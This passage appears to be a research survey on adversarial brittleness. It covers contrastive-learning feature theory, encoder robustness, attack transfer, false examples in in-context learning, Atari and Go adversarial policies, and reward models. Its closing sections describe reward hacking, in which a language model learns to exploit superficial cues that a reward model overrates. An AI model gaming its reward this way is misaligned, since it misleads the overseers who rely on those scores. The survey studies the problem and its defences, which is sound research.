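### How augmentation selects features

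*Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Wen and Li, 2021) proves which features a contrastive network learns from data that follow a sparse coding model, x = Mz + ξ, with much stronger noise than in Allen-Zhu and Li's version. The features the network learns depend on augmentation, which is how training alters the two copies of an image.

For an input x with a second copy x′, the loss is

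−τ·log( exp(s(x, x′)/τ) / the sum of exp(s(x, u)/τ) over u ),

where u runs over x′ and a batch of other inputs, s is the inner product of two representations, and τ is a constant. The loss is small when x resembles x′ much more than it resembles the other inputs.

Suppose there are 10,000 features in 100 million dimensions, and ignore constants and logarithms. Each input contains only a few features, each with strength 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in every coordinate, so its total length is 0.01 × √100,000,000 = 100. The noise contributes only about 0.01 along any one feature's direction, so a neuron with a threshold could detect the feature easily.

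Without augmentation, x and x′ are identical. If the representation kept everything, the noise would add 100² = 10,000 to their similarity, and each feature would add 1. Between two different inputs, the noise would typically add or subtract only about 1. The noise therefore identifies each input, and it is the easiest way to match the copies. Wen and Li proved that the network's representation of an input then points in almost the same direction as its representation of the noise alone. A linear classifier trained on these representations fails no matter how many labels it gets.

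Wen and Li's augmentation, RandomMask, keeps a random half of the coordinates in one copy and the other half in the second, and doubles the values in both. The noise in different coordinates is independent, so the network can no longer match the two copies by their noise. Each feature is spread thinly over all the coordinates, so either half, once doubled, still contains it at about full strength. Wen and Li proved that each neuron then learns a small number of features, and that for every feature, at least some neurons learn only that one. A linear classifier needs only slightly more labelled examples than there are features. They call this feature decoupling.

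Real networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern. Without augmentation, the learned features looked meaningless. With cropping alone, they were dense mixtures of colours, and adding colour distortion produced clearer edges and shapes. Supervised networks learned similar shapes but many more colour features.

### What the contrastive theory implies for brittleness

The dense directions in Wen and Li's theory contain only noise, unlike the dense mixtures of Allen-Zhu and Li, which consist of real features and predict the label.

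Under their model, contrastive training might nevertheless avoid the mixtures, because it has no label to push every neuron along the common direction Mw*. The features occur independently and with random signs, so the pushes from unrelated features should cancel, leaving specialised neurons. A classifier that combined these neurons would resemble the robust thresholded rule.

However, Wen and Li did not prove anything about attacks, and their theorem does not rule out harmful mixtures. It limits each unwanted feature to a share of the weights somewhat below 1/√d, where d is the number of features, but the mixtures in Allen-Zhu and Li's network had even smaller shares, about k/d.

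The averaging theory also predicts that contrastive encoders are fairly robust, because contrastive learning in effect gives every image its own label, and finer labels made networks more robust in the experiments of Li and colleagues. But in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, an ordinary contrastive encoder with a linear classifier had only 0.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 4/255. The classifier might have averaged features that the encoder had kept separate, as a small network did with CLIP's representations, or the encoder itself may be brittle for reasons that neither theory covers.

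*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) extends the purification theory to pretraining and reports that adversarial training purifies features under contrastive learning too. Ordinary contrastive training therefore seems to leave the features impure. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) describes a method that alters the representations during training instead of the images. The method strengthened the robust features but did not suppress the non-robust ones.

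Real photographs also differ from the model, and Wen and Li suggest that a hierarchical model, in which features combine into larger features, would describe images better. Their network has one hidden layer, and its thresholds follow a partly preset schedule.

### How robust self-supervised encoders are

Comparisons of self-supervised and supervised encoders have given conflicting results. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* reports that contrastive encoders are more sensitive to perturbations than supervised ones, and attributes this to training that pushes apart images of the same class. Mehlman and Narayanan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning Features*, found that self-supervised encoders were less sensitive.

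*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven self-supervised encoders with a supervised one, all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. Averaged over many attacks, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 34.5% for the supervised network and from 74.6% to 40.5% for MoCoV3, a contrastive encoder. Three of the seven self-supervised encoders (DINO, SwAV and SimCLR) had slightly lower accuracy under attack than the supervised network, although Çağatan and colleagues describe the self-supervised encoders as consistently more robust.

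The ranking also changes with the test. The supervised encoder did best under a single-step attack on CIFAR-10 with linear probing, with 42.8% accuracy compared with 19.4% to 37.9% for the others. It did worst after fine-tuning, which continues to train the encoder's weights on the new task. When the task was to label every pixel of an image, all eight encoders lost 73% to 78% of their performance.

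Design details seem to matter at least as much as labels. The first version of MoCo lost 71% of its ImageNet accuracy under attack and the third lost 46%, although both are contrastive. Switching from a ResNet to a vision transformer made MoCoV3 less robust and DINO more robust. These figures are averages that include fairly weak attacks, so an accuracy of 40% does not mean an encoder would withstand a strong attack.

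The image-text model CLIP is also vulnerable to small perturbations. It can classify an image without further training by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a rose". *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports that a ten-step PGD attack at 4/255 reduced its accuracy from 65.4% to 0.0% on a set of flower photographs and from 52.1% to 0.0% on photographs of cars. After adversarial fine-tuning on Tiny ImageNet, the most robust version reached only 5.0% accuracy on the flowers under attack and 28.9% without an attack. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) attributes such poor results to fine-tuning on a classification task that differs too much from CLIP's original training.

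### Whether attacks transfer between objectives

If brittle features are specific to one training objective, perturbations should transfer well between models trained on the same objective and badly between models trained on different ones. The Peking University group found this on CIFAR-10, where perturbations transferred well among three supervised architectures but poorly between supervised and contrastive ResNets.

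Part of the gap in a related test came from the attack. Attacking the contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. That loss includes random augmentations and an extra output layer that a classifier does not use, and an attack that left out both lowered accuracy to 59.8%. Pushing an image's representation as far as possible from its original position lowered it to 33.2%, while attacking the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. The group accepts that the distinction between objectives is not absolute.

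Sharing an objective does not guarantee transfer either. Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, tested four CLIP models with different architectures and found that perturbations made for one mostly failed against the others at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. The small radius may explain much of this, since Crawford and colleagues found that most attacks that succeeded at 1/255 hardly affected other networks, even those of the same architecture. *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability Regarding Unimodal Models and Vision-Language Pre-training* (2024) also found that similar design helps, with attacks on the image-text model ALBEF transferring better to the nearly identical TCL than to CLIP.

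An attacker can also design perturbations specifically to transfer. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes universal perturbations, which each work on many images and also transfer between CLIP models, datasets and tasks. Different encoders must therefore share some weaknesses, even if an ordinary attack on one encoder often misses them.

### What fine-tuned models inherit

Most people adapt a public encoder rather than pretrain their own, so a weakness in one encoder could affect many models. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 classifiers from 21 families of public encoders, using four datasets and four ways of fine-tuning, and made about 20,000 comparisons between them.

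Their simplest attack uses only the public encoder B. It runs PGD to maximise

1 − cos( B(x + δ), B(x) ),

which turns the image's representation away from its original direction. The attacker needs no labels and does not have to know what task the final model performs. This attack was more effective than a strong method that repeatedly queries the target model, and nearly as effective as an attack with full access to it. Brittleness in the encoder evidently survives fine-tuning often enough to be useful to an attacker. The attack also works without a classification loss, so the weaknesses it exploits are not specific to that loss. But the target and the attacked encoder share their starting weights, so its success does not imply transfer between encoders trained separately.

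Fine-tuning changes some weaknesses more than others. Çağatan and colleagues ranked their eight encoders by how much accuracy each lost under attack on ImageNet, then compared this with the ranking after fine-tuning on other datasets. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.12 for perturbations made separately for each image, but 0.88 for universal perturbations. Eight encoders are too few for precise estimates, but the difference would make sense if universal perturbations exploit directions that many images share and that fine-tuning on a new dataset leaves largely unchanged.

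## Whether the results hold for language models and reinforcement learning

Most theorems about brittle image classifiers assume that the training data stay fixed, every input has a label, inputs are lists of continuous numbers, and the attacker can make only changes that are small in some norm. Pretraining without labels violates only one of these assumptions, while language models and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions, violate more.

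| Setting | Training data | Labels | Inputs | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from examples in a prompt (theory) | Fixed | Yes | Continuous | Alters the query or replaces examples |
| Reinforcement learning | Change as the agent improves | None, only rewards | Screen images or board positions | Shifts what the agent sees, or plays against it |
| Reward models for language models | Usually fixed | Which of two responses people prefer | Text | Rewords text, or is the language model in training |

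A mechanism can outlast the assumptions of its proof, but researchers then have to prove it again or measure it.

### False examples in a prompt

A language model can learn a new task from a few solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Theorists study it in small transformers, the architecture behind language models. Much of the earlier mathematics still applies because they give these transformers lists of numbers instead of words.

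Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, studied linear regression. Each prompt contains M inputs xᵢ with outputs yᵢ = ⟨w, xᵢ⟩, and the model has to predict the output for a new query. The vector w is hidden and changes from prompt to prompt. Their simplest model has one layer and a linear form of attention. Other researchers had shown that training teaches it to perform one step of gradient descent on the examples, so its prediction is, up to a constant factor,

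(1/M) × the sum of yᵢ·⟨xᵢ, x_query⟩.

The prediction is a sum, so one extreme term can outweigh all the others. Anwar and colleagues proved that an attacker who replaces a single example can produce any prediction, at every stage of training. With 20 dimensions and 40 examples, outputs and inner products both have a typical size of √20 ≈ 4.5. If the attacker changes only an output, shifting the prediction by 4.5 takes a false output of about 40, nine times the usual size. If the attacker instead changes the input so that it points in the same direction as the query, it needs only about twice the usual length.

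Eight-layer transformers built like GPT-2 showed a similar weakness. Adversarial training worked surprisingly well. Training against three false examples significantly protected the models against seven, and adversarial fine-tuning of an ordinary model was about as effective as adversarial training from the start.

The model is vulnerable because it has learned an algorithm that works on ordinary prompts but cannot discard outliers. Brittle features in the data can't explain this vulnerability, because the inputs and w are equally likely to point in any direction, so no direction is more predictive than another. Attacks transferred well between models with three or six layers, but poorly between larger ones that differed only in their random initialisation. The poor transfer would make sense if there are no brittle patterns for the models to share. However, the test required the second model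 to give one particular wrong number, and such targeted attacks also transfer less well than untargeted ones between image classifiers.

Anwar and colleagues compare their result to Frei and colleagues' proof that training favours accurate but brittle networks. This is only an analogy because no theorem covers both cases. The attacker in Anwar and colleagues' work also replaces whole examples with no limit on their size, which is closer to corrupting a dataset than to making an adversarial perturbation.

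### Small changes to the query

*Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) considers an attacker who can change each coordinate of the query by up to ε but can't change the in-context examples. The paper adapts the example of one strong feature and many weak ones. In task c, coordinate c equals the label y, and every other coordinate is a random value between 0 and λy. The strong feature's position changes from task to task, so the model has to find it from the in-context examples.

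For a one-layer linear transformer with weights between 0 and 1, they proved which weights minimise the pretraining loss. Multiplying out these solutions gives two simple rules. After standard pretraining, the score is a positive number times the sum of the query's coordinates. After adversarial pretraining at a suitable radius, it is approximately a positive number times

the sum over coordinates i of mᵢ·xᵢ, where mᵢ is the average of y·xᵢ in the examples.

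With 100 coordinates and λ = 0.1, weak coordinates average 0.05 in the direction of the label. The standard rule gives a clean score of 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, and an attack with ε = 0.15 lowers it by 100 × 0.15 = 15, which makes the answer wrong. The other rule gives a clean score of 1 + 99 × 0.05² ≈ 1.25, and the same attack lowers it by 0.15 × 5.95 ≈ 0.89, so the answer stays correct. In the experiment, robust accuracy was 0% for the standard model and 100% for the adversarially pretrained one.

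More generally, if strong features have size α and weak ones β, they contribute α² and β² to the second rule instead of α and β. Ignoring constants, an attack of size β defeats the standard model once there are about α/β weak features for every strong one. The adversarially pretrained model withstands the same attack until the ratio reaches about (α/β)². If α is 20 times β, the limits are about 20 and 400 weak features per strong one.

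The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of adversarial pretraining, because the standard model does not really learn from the examples. In the pretraining tasks every coordinate agrees with the label, so adding them up always gives the right label. The theorems also bound the average margin rather than the accuracy. With 10,000 coordinates, a perturbation radius of 0.078 is enough to make all-zero weights optimal, so the model gives no answer, even though a rule that reads the sign of the largest coordinate withstands perturbations of almost 0.5.

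Results on real images were mixed. Adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy, averaged over pairs of classes, from 4% to 72% on handwritten digits and from 21% to 34% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result is still below the 50% that a classifier would get by always giving the same answer.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, removes several of these limits. Each task has two normally distributed classes, which a new random rotation turns in a different direction, and the attacker has an ℓ2 radius. If the coordinates are independent before the rotation, the most robust classifier gives coordinate i the weight

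μᵢ/(σᵢ + τ),

where μᵢ is its mean, σᵢ its variance, and τ a number that grows with the radius. In the earlier two-coordinate example, a radius of 0.5 gives τ ≈ 0.26 and weights of 1.59 and 1.13, almost the same ratio as Ilyas and colleagues' robust training.

Kumano proved that adversarial pretraining on enough tasks brings a linear transformer arbitrarily close to the lowest possible robust error on new tasks, given enough clean examples in the prompt. The proof requires at least as many layers as there are different variances among the informative coordinates. With two or more different variances, standard pretraining leaves a fixed gap from the lowest robust error, even with unlimited data. With only one, standard pretraining is enough because the same direction is best with or without an attacker.

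All the tasks share the same means and variances, so a new task differs only in its rotation. The main theorems also describe the best weights, not how training reaches them. Kumano proved convergence only for a two-layer model in which training changes a single matrix. These results extend the distinction between robust and non-robust features to transformers, but reveal little about how the weights come to favour one kind.

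Adversarial pretraining raised the robust accuracy of six-layer transformers with ordinary attention from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered their clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. The test used pairs of unseen classes from Caltech-256, a set of object photographs. Large language models might benefit in the same way, but this is still a conjecture.

### Sensitive directions in Atari agents

In reinforcement learning, a policy chooses actions to collect reward. Nobody labels the correct action, so a perturbation that changes the action may do no harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2021) therefore defines brittleness by the total reward. A direction is highly sensitive if a small shift along it greatly lowers that reward, while a random shift of the same size hardly changes it.

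Korkmaz trained agents on six Atari games, computed a perturbation from a single frame, and added it to every frame of another episode of the same game or a different one. The table shows the drop in score as a share of the gap between normal and worst possible play. The first attack method produces sparser perturbations than the second.

| Game | Random noise | Same game, first method | Other game, first method | Other game, second method |
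|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 7.8% | 76.4% | 49.6% | 2.2% |
| RoadRunner | 2.7% | 96.1% | 81.6% | 91.9% |
| JamesBond | 3.8% | 61.2% | 91.0% | 30.4% |
| CrazyClimber | 5.4% | 98.0% | 99.3% | 3.6% |
| TimePilot | 3.1% | 51.7% | 31.2% | 1.7% |
| Pong | 4.5% | 100.0% | 94.6% | 96.6% |

Within a game, perturbing in one direction often ruined play in many different situations. The evidence that games share these directions is less consistent. With the second method, the perturbation did less damage than random noise in three of the six games.

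Adversarially trained agents had some of the same weaknesses as standard agents. Perturbations along directions computed from standard agents reduced their scores by between 40% and 100% when the directions came from the same game, and by between 24% and 66% when they came from another game.

Korkmaz argues that these directions are non-robust features of the games, because the perturbations often pushed the agent towards one action. That action accounted for 71% of the changed actions in CrazyClimber but only 19% in TimePilot. This interpretation is a conjecture. Korkmaz also proved that in a linear policy, under mild conditions, the weight vector of a harmful action is itself a highly sensitive direction. The shape of the policy could therefore cause the push towards one action, even if the direction carries no useful information about the game. A better test would adapt the relabelling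 experiment of Ilyas and colleagues to see whether a new agent can learn from the perturbations alone.

### Opponents that beat Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though amateurs can beat it. It lures KataGo into serious blunders, usually involving a group of stones that forms a ring. The attack also worked on other Go programs, and human experts can carry it out unaided.

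Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added hand-made positions of this kind to KataGo's training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to train. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. They then trained new opponents against each defended program. The middle column shows how much the defended program searched before each move.

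| Defence | Search steps per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against the attacks used in training but not against new ones. The opponent that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the defender's training compute, though it won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 steps per move. Most of the new attacks were variants of the ring. People can easily handle these variants, but the programs did not generalise smoothly from one variant to the next.

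The attack on KataGo is a weaker analogue of adversarial perturbations than the Atari experiments are. The opponent makes legal moves that lead, over a whole game, to positions that are rare in KataGo's training, but it cannot alter KataGo's input directly. There is therefore no norm that measures the size of the attack, and no nearby unaltered input that KataGo handles correctly. The failure is closer to poor generalisation to unusual inputs.

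The failure may still involve a brittle feature in a looser sense. KataGo's developer conjectured that convolutional networks judge whether a group is safe by learning a local rule that usually works but fails on large rings. The vision transformer's defeat suggests that convolution is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself that have the same blind spots.

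### Brittle cues in reward models

Developers often train language models with reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score responses. The usual loss for a pair of responses is

log( 1 + exp( R(rejected) − R(preferred) ) ).

A reward model's loss is the logistic loss applied to a difference of scores, so any cue that predicts the preferred response lowers the loss, as any cue that predicts the label does in image classification. In its review of earlier work, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) lists length, formatting and agreement with the user among the cues that reward models pick up.

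*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models on inputs altered in ways that should not change which response is better. In the benchmark's mathematics questions, correct and incorrect answers always use different formats. Swapping the formats reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Other edits, some adversarial, pushed accuracy below chance in many cases.

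They then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. The table compares it with a standard one.

| Type of question | Standard, original text | Standard, altered text | Paraphrase-trained, original text | Paraphrase-trained, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
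| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Paraphrase training reduced the accuracy lost when the text changed, including under kinds of edit the model had not trained on. But it also lowered accuracy on the original text, and the standard model remained more accurate on safety questions even after the edits.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies the idea of Ilyas and colleagues more directly. It attributes such reversals to "unstable features" that predict preferences but become unreliable when the wording changes. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find features whose average difference between two responses shifts sharply after an edit. Suppressing the features that the edits activated most reduced wrong preferences without retraining.

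However, an unstable feature, as defined, need not predict anything on ordinary text. A feature that is inactive on normal responses and active only on altered ones would qualify. The experiments therefore measure which features change when a response is edited, and it is still a hypothesis that these features are also useful.

### When the language model exploits the reward

A reward model can fail without an outside attacker, because training the language model is itself a search for responses with high scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that accuracy on the original responses does not guarantee accuracy on the new ones this search produces.

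*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example with three possible responses. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because the third response has a misleading cue. Suppose the language model initially produces them 60%, 39% and 1% of the time. Training changes each probability in proportion to

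(original probability) × exp( reward/λ ),

where a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Average quality starts at 0.78. At λ = 0.05 it rises to 0.88, mainly because the second response becomes rare. At λ = 0.002 the third response takes over and quality falls to 0.40. Moderate use of an imperfect reward can therefore help even when heavy use does harm.

An image attacker reverses a cue in an existing input, whereas a language model trained against a reward model learns to produce new responses in which the cue is strong. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that this exploitation of the reward model, known as reward hacking, mostly relies on superficial features of readable text that correlate with high scores. In both cases, a feature stops predicting the right answer once the attack or the training optimises against it.

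### Adversarial training of reward models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to find responses that one reward model scores high and another scores very low. Human judges confirmed that the attack succeeded in 79% to 100% of cases against three leading reward models. Each reward model had its own weakness, such as giving high scores to text without punctuation.

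They added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data as rejected examples, retrained the reward model, and repeated the process once. A language model could then train against the new reward model for two to three times as many steps before its quality fell. Its best quality improved only slightly, and the procedure took three times as much computing. Accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, without the loss in clean accuracy that is common with images.

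The attacks hardly transferred between reward models, but the method almost guarantees this by searching for responses on which two models disagree. Nakkiran's method for constructing adversarial "bugs" in images excluded shared weaknesses in a similar way. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their attack can miss responses that every reward model overrates. Cues that all the models learn from human preferences could be the hardest to remove with this method, although it did limit the usual growth in response length in a simulated test.

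Each comparison also records only one overall judgement of a response with many qualities. Since finer labels made image classifiers more robust, separate scores for accuracy, tone and other qualities might improve robustness here too, but none of these studies tested that.

### Data that change with the policy

In the growth equations for image classifiers, the data is fixed. In reinforcement learning, the policy partly determines which inputs it receives next, so quantities such as Σα^q and Σβ^q in Li and Li's patch model would change as the weights change.

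The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, lists this problem in its research agenda as one on which it knows of no earlier work. In *Learning Theory*, AISI asks whether theories of supervised training can be extended to a setting where policy and experience develop together, and how the states that training settles into would then behave.

The feedback could strengthen or weaken an agent's reliance on a brittle cue. The agent might keep visiting situations where the cue works, and so come to rely on it more. This may happen in Go self-play, if neither copy of the program ever builds the positions that would expose their shared mistake. Alternatively, the agent might exploit the cue until it fails, and then learn from the failure.

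*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes evidence that repeatedly updating a reward model with new data reduces over-optimisation only under particular choices of how to update it and which old data to keep. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* trains a transformer to infer the best actions from corrupted rewards, alongside a population of attackers that learn to corrupt them. A theory of such training would have to track the weights of both the transformer and the attackers at once, along with the data they generate for each other.
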